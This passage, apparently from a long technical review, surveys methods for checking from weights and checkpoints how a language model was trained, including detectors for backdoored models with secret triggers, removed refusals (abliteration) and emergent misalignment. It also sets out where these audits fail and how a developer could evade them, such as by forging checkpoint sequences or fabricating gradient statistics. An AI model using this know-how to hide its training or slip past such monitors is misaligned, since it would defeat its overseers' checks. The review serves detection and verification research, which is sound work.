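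Bao and colleagues also checked whether high-scoring models behave worse. They tested 300 fine-tuned models with four automated attacks, which search for prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. The rank correlation between the score and the attacks' success rate ranged from 0.72 for Mistral to 0.93 for Llama. Much of this correlation arises because models trained to comply are easier to attack than models trained to refuse. Controlling for the objective and the stage of training reduced the correlation to 0.52 for Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo, and −0.18 for Mistral. The score is therefore a fairly good guide to what kind of training a model had, but it does not reliably show which of two similarly trained models is more dangerous. A verifier can test that by attacking both models.

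### Reading the largest changes

TRACE answers only the question that its reference models pose. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, try to discover what a model learned without any reference models except the base. They apply a standard decomposition to the displacement of a weight matrix:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term adds one direction u to the layer's output when the input contains one pattern v. The singular value σ gives the strength of this response, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, record how closely its activations line up with each direction, and flag any new text whose activations fall outside the usual range.

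They tested this on models with backdoors. A backdoored model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a particular word. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of the model's responses to triggered prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth, it caught 67%, probably because the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations.

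This method is more useful for monitoring a model in service than for checking its history. A verifier with a finished model doesn't know what the trigger is, and the method can't reveal the backdoor unless the trigger appears in the conversations the verifier runs.

The method can still give a verifier clues about ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations that aligned with it most and the ten that aligned with it least, then had another language model describe what the conversations had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen did use emoji more often, including them in 50% of its answers to prompts where they would be appropriate, compared with 26%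 for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with a sample of it. About 0.1% of the examples concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and three directions matched them. Political text made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples, but no direction matched it. Mathematics made up between 4.8% and 7.7%, but only 1.5% of the directions related to it.

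Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a subject can be present in the data without changing the model's behaviour much, and OLMo was indeed still bad at mathematics. That's a reasonable defence of the method as a way to find new behaviours, but a verifier who finds no direction matching a subject has only very weak evidence that the subject was missing from the data. If political text can make up 3% of the data without leaving a direction of its own, a few hundred exploits might not leave one either.

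The leading directions also seem to be a poor substitute for TRACE's references. When Bao and colleagues adapted this decomposition to detect harmful fine-tuning, its AUROC was 0.57 to 0.66 in their four main tests, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for TRACE. The comparison is a little unfair to the *Watch the Weights* method, because Bao and colleagues applied it to matrices it wasn't designed for.

### Detecting removed refusals

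Some changes are easier to recognise because of how people make them. Users who want an open model without refusals often edit its weights to suppress the pattern of activations associated with refusing, a procedure called abliteration. It needs little or no further training and tends to change each matrix along very few directions.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines two measurements to detect this. One is the share of the displacement's squared size that lies in its strongest direction:

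E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

averaged over matrices in the middle layers. If a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9/11, or 82%. The other measurement comes from activations. The verifier finds the average difference between the activations that harmful and harmless prompts produce in the base model, measures how much of that difference remains in the suspect model, and divides the second by the first. The ratio is about 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it.

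The measurements make up for each other's weaknesses. The activation ratio covers only one direction, so it can miss edits that remove refusals along several. The weight measurement catches those edits, but it also responds to harmless edits that are concentrated, and it doesn't show whether an edit removed refusals or strengthened them.

On 57 altered models and 37 benign ones, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the weights alone and 0.84 for the activations alone. When Hurtado set the cut-off using some families of models and applied it to a family that had been left out, the audit caught 90% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the benign ones. The 11% may be an underestimate, because none of the benign models had been trained to refuse more. The audit fails if its reference is false or if someone with full access trains the model to evade it.

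The detector works best on models whose developers aren't hiding anything, and many of these developers advertise their models as "uncensored". It would help a platform that hosts thousands of models decide which ones to examine first. An 11% false positive rate is acceptable for that purpose, but too high for accusing a developer of making a false claim.

### Finding text that could have caused the change

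A verifier would ideally go further and recover the training data itself. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, try to find data that would produce the observed displacement. They start with a large pool of public text and compute, for each passage x, the step u(x) that training on it would cause. They then look for a set of passages whose steps, added together, point as far as possible in the direction the model actually moved:

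maximise Σ u(x) · (θ_final − θ₀)

Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to be near-copies of each other, so the method builds the set one passage at a time, taking account of those already chosen. Steps computed at the starting weights also become less accurate as the model moves away from them. Since there are no intermediate checkpoints, Morris and colleagues instead use evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two models.

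In the main test, the unknown model was a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights that had learned to sort news articles into four topics. Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 passages from 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, used the unknown model to label them, and trained a new model on the result. The new model sorted 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages labelled in the same way and 88% for the original. On two other tasks, the new models fell further short of the originals, scoring 60% against 88% when there were 14 categories and 64% against 81% when telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

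None of the selected passages came from the real training set, which consisted of news articles, and they were only slightly closer to it than random passages were. On a measure of the distance between two sets of texts, the random passages were 1.11 from the real data and the selected ones 1.07. When Morris and colleagues replaced the selected passages with real training examples, the distance fell to 0.685. The method found a useful substitute for the training data. If Wikipedia passages can push a model in roughly the same direction as news articles, a verifier can't use that direction to prove that the developer used news articles.

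The results improved when the pool included some of the real training data, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the method might then be able to find that data. A verifier could therefore mix its 1,000 exploits with a million ordinary programs and count how many of the exploits the method selects. If it selected 600, that would be good evidence that the model had trained on exploits. It would be weaker evidence for any particular exploit, since training on a paraphrase would change the weights in a similar way. The method also assumes that the verifier knows the starting weights, the optimizer and the number of training steps, and the developer may be the only source for the last two.

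### Does the shape of the change reveal the training method?

A developer might also claim that it did or didn't use reinforcement learning. A third party could try to check this from the shape of the displacement, meaning how its size is spread over directions, layers and individual weights.

The singular values of the weight change reveal the use of LoRA more clearly than anything else. With a rank-8 LoRA, the change in each matrix has at most eight nonzero singular values, whatever the data or training method. A verifier that finds exactly eight for every matrix can be fairly confident that the developer used LoRA or compressed the change afterwards. But developers can use LoRA with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show which one they used.

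LoRA also changes the direction of the displacement. Bao and colleagues trained models on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. For each method, they took the direction from the non-harmful models to the harmful ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was 0.951 for OLMo but only between 0.003 and 0.006 for the other three base models. LoRA references still ranked fully fine-tuned models by their share of harmful examples, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Perhaps the overlap is small but consistent. In a space with half a billion dimensions, about the number of weights involved, two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.00004, so 0.005 is far more than chance would produce.

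There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. Five of the backdoored models in *Watch the Weights* were trained on tampered human feedback with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The method flagged 99.8% of their responses to triggered prompts, so reinforcement learning can also leave readable directions. TRACE has been tested only on supervised fine-tuning, and Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and training in several stages to future work. They also tried a detector that uses only statistics on the spread of the singular values, and its AUROC for harmful training was between 0.63 and 0.68. Neither study tried to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, so a verifier can't use their results to check a claim about which one the developer used.

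### When the starting point is wrong

All these methods depend on the starting point being what the verifier thinks it is. Suppose a developer trains its own base model on the exploits, fine-tunes it on harmless conversations, and gives the verifier both models. The displacement will reflect only the fine-tuning on conversations, because subtracting the base weights removes the effect of the exploits along with the rest of the base model's training.

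Choosing the wrong reference model by mistake does less damage. Hurtado compared an altered version of Qwen with the model as it was before instruction training, when the right reference was the model after it. The share of the change in the strongest direction fell from 100% to 77%, but the audit still detected the edit.

The weights can also help establish which family a model belongs to. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 fine-tuned image models from the three families that share an architecture and removed the labels. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the models into three groups without error, based on the distances between their weights. Correct grouping matters for the learned reference, since replacing 10% of the models in a family with models from other families lowered the probe's accuracy by 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

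If a model turns out to belong to a public family, the verifier can download the public original and subtract that instead of the intermediate version the developer supplied. The displacement will then include the effects of any hidden training since the original, but also those of all the legitimate training, which may make the hidden part harder to find.

None of this helps with a frontier model that a developer trained from scratch. Its starting point is a set of random weights, and the change from there covers the entire run. To use TRACE, the verifier would have to train several models from those same random weights, at a cost comparable to the developer's. Using models with different starting weights would be cheaper, but Horwitz and colleagues found that a linear classifier did no better than guessing in that case. The verifier can examine the later stages of such a run if it can get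 the developer's base model and be sure that the model is authentic. It then has to take the base model's history on trust or check it in some other way.

### When the comparison models are wrong

The reference models also have to resemble the unknown one, but not closely in every respect. Bao and colleagues built their harmful references from one public collection of harmful requests and tested them on models trained on another. The correlation between the score and the share of harmful examples was above 0.93 in seven of eight cases and 0.79 in the eighth. Halving or doubling the rank of the LoRA add-on made almost no difference.

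TRACE failed to detect a different kind of harm. Bao and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that made them produce toxic text whenever the prompt contained a certain nonsense word. TRACE's AUROC on these models was 0.232, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It usually scored the backdoored model lower than the clean one, so a verifier relying on it would have been more suspicious of the clean model. The method had no reference for this kind of training, and the part of the displacement that overlapped with its references looked benign.

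After Bao and colleagues added 24 backdoored models to the references, the average AUROC rose to 0.721, ranging from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen. With only eight backdoored references, the average was still about 0.35. All 24 used the same trigger word as the models under test, and a real verifier would not know that word.

Training in several stages causes a similar problem. In the three-weight example, suppose a first stage changes the weights by 0.5μ_C, and a second stage of ordinary fine-tuning then adds 4.5μ_N. A checkpoint saved between the two stages would score 1, but the final score is 0.5/5 = 0.1, about the same as the average for the 14-billion-weight Qwen models that had no harmful training. The first stage might still affect what the final model does.

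## What does a sequence of checkpoints add?

In the two-stage example, ordinary fine-tuning brought the TRACE score down from 1 to 0.1. A verifier that also has the checkpoint between the stages can score each stage separately, and the same formula gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The main benefit of a sequence is that the verifier can subtract each checkpoint from the next and study short stretches of training before later changes obscure earlier ones.

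### Distance and the number of steps

The most obvious thing to measure between two checkpoints is how far apart they are. If u₁, u₂, …, u_T are the updates in between, then

‖u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + ‖u₂‖ + … + ‖u_T‖

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The left side is the length of the net displacement and the right side is the length of the path that the weights took.

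Ten steps of length 1 in the same direction end 10 units from the start, and so do a hundred steps of length 1 that are each at right angles to all the others, because √100 = 10. A space with millions of dimensions has room for many such steps, and two unrelated directions in it are almost always close to perpendicular. A run whose weights changed and then returned to their starting values would have a displacement of zero.

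A displacement of 10 therefore means that the path was at least 10 units long and, if no step was longer than 1, that the run took at least ten steps. It sets no maximum on either. This limits its use for checking how much computing a run used, because a developer that wants to hide computing will report too few steps, and the displacement rules out only the most extreme understatements.

More checkpoints raise the minimum. The table shows what a verifier would measure in the run with a hundred perpendicular steps.

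| Steps between checkpoints | Number of gaps | Length of each gap | Minimum path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

An extra checkpoint can never lower the minimum length, because a route through a third point is at least as long as the straight line. But in this example the verifier needs four times as many gaps between checkpoints to double the minimum, and it gets the true length only if the developer saved every step.

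The measured length also depends on checkpoint spacing, so the lengths of two runs are comparable only if their developers saved checkpoints equally often. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024), which studies how the direction of training changes along the path, mentions length for runs with unequal numbers of sampled checkpoints as a topic for future work.

### How much data fits in a gap

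A large model can train on billions of tokens between checkpoints. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists a checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 at step 928,646, after 3,896 billion tokens. That is about 4.2 million tokens per step, or 4.2 billion between checkpoints that are 1,000 steps apart. A thousand exploits of 500 tokens each would fill about an eighth of one step. They would make up about one in 8,400 of the tokens between those checkpoints, compared with about one in a thousand in the GPT-2 run described earlier.

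Checkpoints are often densest at the start of training. For Pythia, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000 and 3,000, then one checkpoint every 10,000 steps. This spacing suits researchers who study how a model first learns language, but a verifier worried about what a developer added late in training would want checkpoints to be densest near the end.

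The checkpoints may not form a single line either. The same study uses checkpoints from three stages of OLMo 3's training, and the step count restarts at each stage, so there are three different checkpoints for step 1,000. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with 1.48 billion weights, saved it every 5,000 to 10,000 steps during the main run, and then started separate branches from several of these checkpoints. Each branch got another 5 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero, followed by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and then reinforcement learning. A verifier that received only the checkpoints from the main run would know nothing about the branches, and the released model is usually at the end of one.

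### When did a phase begin?

A verifier might hope to see from the weights when one phase of training gave way to another. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, located such a transition in Pythia using only checkpoint weights. They looked at the readout, the last matrix in a language model. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by multiplying that token's row w by the activations h from the last layer. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

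Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

so it can change because the activations changed, because the readout changed, or because both did.

He and colleagues described every row at every checkpoint as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary shared across checkpoints, which let them follow each direction as it grew, turned or faded. They used 32 public checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and one OLMo 2 model. The dictionaries accounted for 81% to 92% of the variation in the rows. In all three Pythia models, the readout reorganised between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In the same period, categories of words such as animals became readable from the rows.

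But the timing of this transition depends on more than the data. He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million weights from the same starting weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three of these models differed only in the learning rate of the readout, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, or four times that. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier, with little effect on the final loss. A verifier that saw an unusually early transition in somebody else's model could therefore not tell whether the developer had used different data or changed one setting. Each run was done only once, but the data was identical, so a changed setting is hard to dismiss as an explanation.

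The study also found a case where the model's outputs lagged behind what it had learned. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia with 1 billion weights ranked "is" above "are" at step 1,000. When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same activations, "are" ranked higher, so the activations already contained information that the early readout didn't express. A verifier that dates a skill by when correct answers appear may therefore date it too late.

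### When did the model see a particular text?

He and colleagues knew how their models had been trained and described what happened along the way. Choi and colleagues come closer to working out an unknown fact about a run from released checkpoints, but their method requires candidate texts. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

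Choi and colleagues then look at how much M rises from one checkpoint to the next. In GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion weights, memorisation of a stretch of training data was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then declined. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model. For Pythia, they used only a tenth of the training data and a few checkpoints on either side of each stretch.

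Earlier checkpoints can reveal traces of training data that may have faded from the finished model. A verifier with 1,000 exploits could calculate their average memorisation at each of 20 checkpoints. If it jumps at the twelfth and then slowly declines, the model probably trained on the exploits between the eleventh and the twelfth. The main alternative explanation is that the model trained on similar code at that point and got better at predicting all exploits. The verifier can check this by running the same test on newly written exploits. If their average also jumps, the original exploits may not have been in the data.

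### Learning rates and sudden jumps

Without candidate texts, the verifier has to work with the size and shape of the gaps. A lower learning rate makes each step shorter, so a long decline in the size of the gaps might mean that the developer was lowering the rate. But gaps also shrink if the checkpoints are fewer steps apart or if successive updates increasingly cancel each other out. In the perpendicular example, halving the length of each of the 100 steps reduces the gap from 10 units to 5, and so does taking only 25 steps of the original length.

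The saved optimizer files are a much better source of learning rates. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) loaded the rates from the released optimizer checkpoints in order to continue training Pythia and OLMo 2 models at the right values.

An unusually large gap between checkpoints is also ambiguous. It may mean that the developer joined two runs together, that a declared stage began with new data and a higher learning rate, or that a checkpoint is missing. If one of a series of evenly spaced checkpoints is missing, the gap is up to twice as long as its neighbours when the steps all point the same way, and about 1.4 times as long when they are perpendicular. A verifier could reasonably ask the developer to explain a large gap, but shouldn't treat it as proof of fraud.

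### Which layers moved?

The verifier can also measure each layer separately. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, did this for a type of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and programming. For each weight matrix, they calculated the relative change

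‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

Training on mathematics changed the weights most in all three models. Within each model, the changes were largest in the attention and feed-forward matrices, while the small normalisation layers hardly changed.

The training settings explain some of the differences between subjects, so these results don't establish that each subject leaves its own pattern. Ghosh and colleagues trained all the models with LoRA. For mathematics and science, they attached it to the attention and feed-forward matrices, but for programming only to the attention matrices, so the feed-forward matrices could not change. They didn't attach it to the normalisation layers for any subject, which is enough to explain why those layers barely changed. The programming runs also used half the learning rate and made one pass through the data instead of two. Mathematics and science shared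 these settings, so the difference between them is better evidence of an effect of subject, but they used different datasets and may have trained for different numbers of steps.

A developer can also choose which layers to train. Based partly on these measurements, Ghosh and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-weight model on programming, using LoRA in only its first two and last two layers. Its success rate on one set of programming problems was 10.1%, compared with 6.3% for the earlier version and 8.8% for the base model. The measurements are therefore useful to developers, but a verifier that found changes in only those four layers would learn which layers the developer chose and very little about the subject of the training.

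Ghosh and colleagues compared each model only before and after training, not at checkpoints in between. They describe runs they set up themselves and don't try to identify how an unfamiliar model was trained. They also had no matching runs with supervised fine-tuning, so a verifier can't use their results to distinguish it from the training method they studied.

### Trying to identify the training from its early checkpoints

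*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) includes a small test of this kind. Gogulapati trained 15 networks to classify pictures of clothing. Five learned from the correct labels, five from labels that he shuffled once at the start, and five from labels that he reshuffled before every pass through the data. He grouped the networks in threes, one for each kind of label, and the networks in each group started with the same weights and saw the pictures in the same order.

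Gogulapati treated the weights coming into each neuron as a point in space and studied the shape of the cloud of points at 22 checkpoints. The method draws a ball around every point and lets the balls grow. As the balls overlap, they form loops, which later fill in. A loop's persistence is the difference between the ball sizes at which it appears and disappears. Averaged over training, the total persistence in the middle hidden layer was 4.36 with correct labels, 2.74 with labels shuffled once, and 2.58 with labels that kept changing.

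The networks with correct labels had the highest value in all five groups. But with only five groups, the smallest p-value the test could give was 0.0625, or 0.44 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gogulapati does not claim statistical significance.

He then tried to predict the kind of labels from the first five passes through the data, always testing the classifier on a group of networks it had not learned from. Using the shape of the cloud, it was right for 9 of the 15 networks, compared with 5 for guessing. It was right for 10 using simpler measurements, such as the size of the weights and the spread of the points, and for 9 using both. But the simpler measurements also included the training loss and the size of the gradients, which a verifier with only checkpoints would not have. The cloud features came from the weights alone, but there were 1,090 of them and only 12 networks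 to learn from each time, so 9 out of 15 is very weak evidence for or against the idea.

By the end of training, a verifier would hardly need the sequence, because two measurements of the last checkpoint could tell the three kinds of labels apart. The first is accuracy on new pictures, which was 89% for networks trained on correct labels and about 10%, the same as guessing, for those trained on shuffled labels. The second is how spread out the neurons are, which separates the two kinds of shuffled labels. In the first layer, the shortest set of links joining 128 neurons had a total length of about 338 when the labels were shuffled once and 101 when they kept changing.

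### Does the sequence look like training?

A sequence of checkpoints may be more useful for checking a developer's account of training than for reconstructing one. Baker and colleagues list checks that could help a verifier who re-runs parts of the training. Two of these checks need only the checkpoints and some test data.

The first is that the size of the weight changes has no abrupt jumps. The second is that the performance of the checkpoints follows a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model improves with more training. For a model of fixed size, a common form is

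L = E + B / D^β

where L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and E, B and β are constants fitted to earlier results. Suppose that E is 2, β is 0.3, and the loss after 100 billion tokens is 3. The formula then predicts a loss of about 2.81 after 200 billion. A checkpoint with a loss of 3.2 at that point would need an explanation.

These checks make some kinds of forgery harder. If a developer joins two separate runs by inserting averages of their checkpoints, the weights may change gradually enough to pass the first check. But averaging two models that had different random starting weights usually produces a network that performs badly, which the second check would probably expose. The forgery is more likely to work if both runs branched from the same checkpoint, because the averages may then perform well.

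An honest run can also fail the check, because performance often improves quickly when the developer lowers the learning rate near the end, which a simple scaling law does not predict. Baker and colleagues warn that such trends are imprecise and may hold only in a limited domain. They also say it is unclear which checks would be enough to rule out forgeries. If the verifier allows for a lot of variation, forgery becomes easier.

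A developer that really trained on the exploits would pass both checks without faking anything, because the checks test whether the checkpoints look like the product of training, and training on forbidden data would produce such checkpoints too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated part of the training of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, for 100,000 steps and 210 billion tokens, with the same architecture, starting weights and batches, except for a number of experiments added to the data. The loss and the size of the gradients suggested that training was stable and that the experiments had done it no harm. A verifier checking those curves would have had little reason to suspect that anyone had altered the data. Some different datasets can even lead to identical checkpoints.

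### Comparing a run with a reference run

A more demanding check compares every step of a run with those of a run that the verifier trusts. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, meant for scientists who verify one another's models. The developer first publishes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure. The verifier then trains a reference model in the same way, using its own share of the data, and records statistics about the gradient and the weights at every step. The developer submits the same statistics for its own run.

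One of these is the effective signal:

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

where ḡ is the average of all the entries in the gradient and σ is their standard deviation. If every entry is 1, the effective signal is 1. If a saboteur reverses the sign of 10% of them, the average falls to 0.8, while the average of the squares stays at 1, so the effective signal is 0.64. In general, reversing a random share s of the entries multiplies the effective signal by about (1 − 2s)², whatever its original value.

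The verifier builds the judge by training a second network on the statistics from the reference run, so that it learns what an ordinary sequence of steps looks like. A step counts as anomalous if it scores above the 99th percentile for a held-out part of the reference run. The judge rejects a submission if more than 30% of its steps are anomalous, or if its average effective signal is less than 40% of the verifier's. It also checks for statistics copied from one pass through the data to the next. Separately, the system re-runs ten short stretches of the developer's training from saved checkpoints.

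So SciCheck does not work from weights alone. Even without the re-runs, it needs gradient statistics from every step, which the developer supplies. With plain gradient descent, the verifier could calculate the effective signal from two successive sets of weights instead, because each step is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate and the signal doesn't depend on scale. But this requires a checkpoint at every step, and it fails for Adam, the optimizer that Nguyen and colleagues used, because Adam adjusts each weight's step separately.

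The tests of the system covered 2,700 runs on three kinds of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some simulated cheats reversed gradient signs, some trained on corrupted labels, and some skipped part of the training and made up its statistics. In the main experiment, the complete system accepted between 3.7% and 5.7% of the dishonest runs, depending on the kind of network. It rejected 4.4% of the honest runs for one kind and none for the other two.

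The re-runs alone did as well as or slightly better than the complete system. The effective-signal check caught every run with at least 30% of the signs reversed. When 10% were reversed, it caught no runs for two kinds of network and 29% of runs for the third. Tuning the judge for each kind of network improved its results, but the tuned judge rejected between 5.2% and 9.6% of honest runs when Nguyen and colleagues tested it with a new reference run.

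The statistics were almost useless for detecting made-up training. The cheats filled the missing part of the record with statistics from their last genuine pass through the data, plus a little noise. No statistical detector had an AUROC above 0.56 for distinguishing these runs from honest ones. Even with the re-runs, the system accepted 31% to 47% of runs in which a tenth of the training was made up, usually because none of the ten re-run stretches fell in that part. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a developer could pass the statistical judge by submitting statistics from a separate, honest run.

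The largest network in these tests was about 1/250 the size of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. A verifier can reuse that run for other submissions with the same published settings, but frontier developers rarely train many models with the same settings.

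## Do probes find drift that the outputs do not show?

Probes fitted to a model's activations might detect behavioural drift (a change in what the model does) before it appears in the outputs. If they do, a verifier could learn something about training that it could not learn by asking the model questions.

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with deliberate security holes, can make it recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. The misalignment often develops gradually over a short fine-tuning run, so researchers can compare the probe's readings with the model's answers at many checkpoints.

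### Seven fixed directions

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor around seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling the model to do the opposite. They paired every instruction with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations in one layer at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. This gave 150 sets of activations of each kind. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

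dₜ = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

Nghiem and colleagues did this once, before any fine-tuning, and kept the directions fixed from then on. At each later checkpoint k, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction:

Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ

Suppose there are only two activations, the direction for honesty is (0.6, 0.8), and the average moves from (10, 5) to (9, 3). The change is (−1, −2), and its dot product with the direction gives a reading of −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2. The model has moved away from honesty as this direction defines it.

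To connect these seven readings to the model's behaviour, Nghiem and colleagues asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had another model, GPT-4o, grade how well aligned the answers were. They then fitted a regressor, a program that predicts a number, to estimate the share of misaligned answers from the readings. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, which is at least five answers if all 72 are usable. The monitor raised an alarm when the regressor predicted more than 6%.

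They tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples per run. They trained the regressors on runs that used insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. The test runs instead used risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. They took a reading every 10 steps, which gave 468 checkpoints across the 36 test runs, 217 of them dangerous.

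The table compares the monitor with regressors that used other measurements of the same checkpoints.

| What the regressor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the average change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
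| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The "evil" direction is a persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find one, they compare a model's activations when it writes responses that show a trait with its activations when it writes responses that don't. The "evil" vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Another type of regressor flagged 8.4% of the safe checkpoints but missed 14.7% of the dangerous ones.

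The overall size of the weight update is a weak baseline, since a regressor using it missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints. Giving the regressor a separate size for each layer cut the misses to 17.1%, without running the model. The trait directions did much better, but the choice of directions mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A regressor using the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8%, so not all seven trait directions were needed.

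Nghiem and colleagues also checked that the monitor wasn't just measuring how much a model had changed. They fine-tuned some models on stories that endorsed recklessness in extreme sports, and others on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. The safe training moved Llama 72% as far in the space of the seven traits as the reckless training did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all runs in this experiment, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

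### Does the alarm come early?

The monitor usually didn't raise an alarm before the bad behaviour appeared, which makes these error rates less valuable to a verifier. Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. In four of those, the monitor first fired before the share of misaligned answers crossed 6%. It first fired at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16 and after it in four.

The earliest alarm came 20 steps before the crossing and the latest came 10 steps after it. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Readings were 10 steps apart, so the net lead across all 24 runs totaled about one checkpoint. The average lead was longest for Llama on risky financial advice, at 10 steps, and was zero for Mistral and Gemma on the same data.

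All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold, so they were really early warnings, which is slightly more encouraging. But four late alarms offset them, and a verifier can't tell in advance whether an alarm will come early or late.

The monitor's main advantage is that it takes little compute. Once calibrated, it needs only 115 short runs of the model per checkpoint, with no written answers and no second model to grade them. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a screening tool for deciding when to run a full behavioural test. That would help a developer that wants to check a model every few minutes during training. A verifier examining 20 checkpoints after training can run the full test on all of them, and in most of these training runs it would have reached the same conclusion at the same checkpoint.

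### Why the readings and the answers agree

This agreement isn't surprising, because fine-tuning changes the answers by changing the activations that produce them. The instructions that define the seven directions also describe the kinds of behaviour the test questions are meant to bring out.

The calibration further shortens the probe's lead over the outputs. The regressor is fitted to predict the share of misaligned answers at the current checkpoint. If it did this perfectly, its prediction would cross 6% exactly when the actual share did, and the lead would be zero in every run. An early alarm is a prediction error, so fitting the regressor more accurately will tend to remove the advance warning. A regressor fitted to the share of misaligned answers 50 steps later might give more notice, though it would also have to predict what data the model will see in the meantime.

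However, there is no theorem that probes can find only what the answers already show. In fact, the theory points the other way. Let X be some fact about training, W the finished weights, and O a set of answers that the model gives. The answers depend on the training only through the weights, so

I(X; O) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The weights therefore contain at least as much information about the training as any set of answers does, and they may contain more.

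A test of a model's outputs can miss a change in rare behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a misaligned answer from 0.1% to 1%. A test with 72 questions would produce no misaligned answers 93% of the time before the change and 48% of the time after it, so a verifier could easily see two clean tests. The probabilities the model assigns to its words would still have changed, and somebody with the weights can calculate them.

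The close agreement in timing is thus a pattern observed in small models that underwent ordinary fine-tuning. TRACE scores, which are computed directly from the weight changes, also broadly rose with the success of attacks on the model. No developer in these experiments was trying to make the activations and the answers diverge, though they can diverge even without such an effort.

### A model that reasons before it answers

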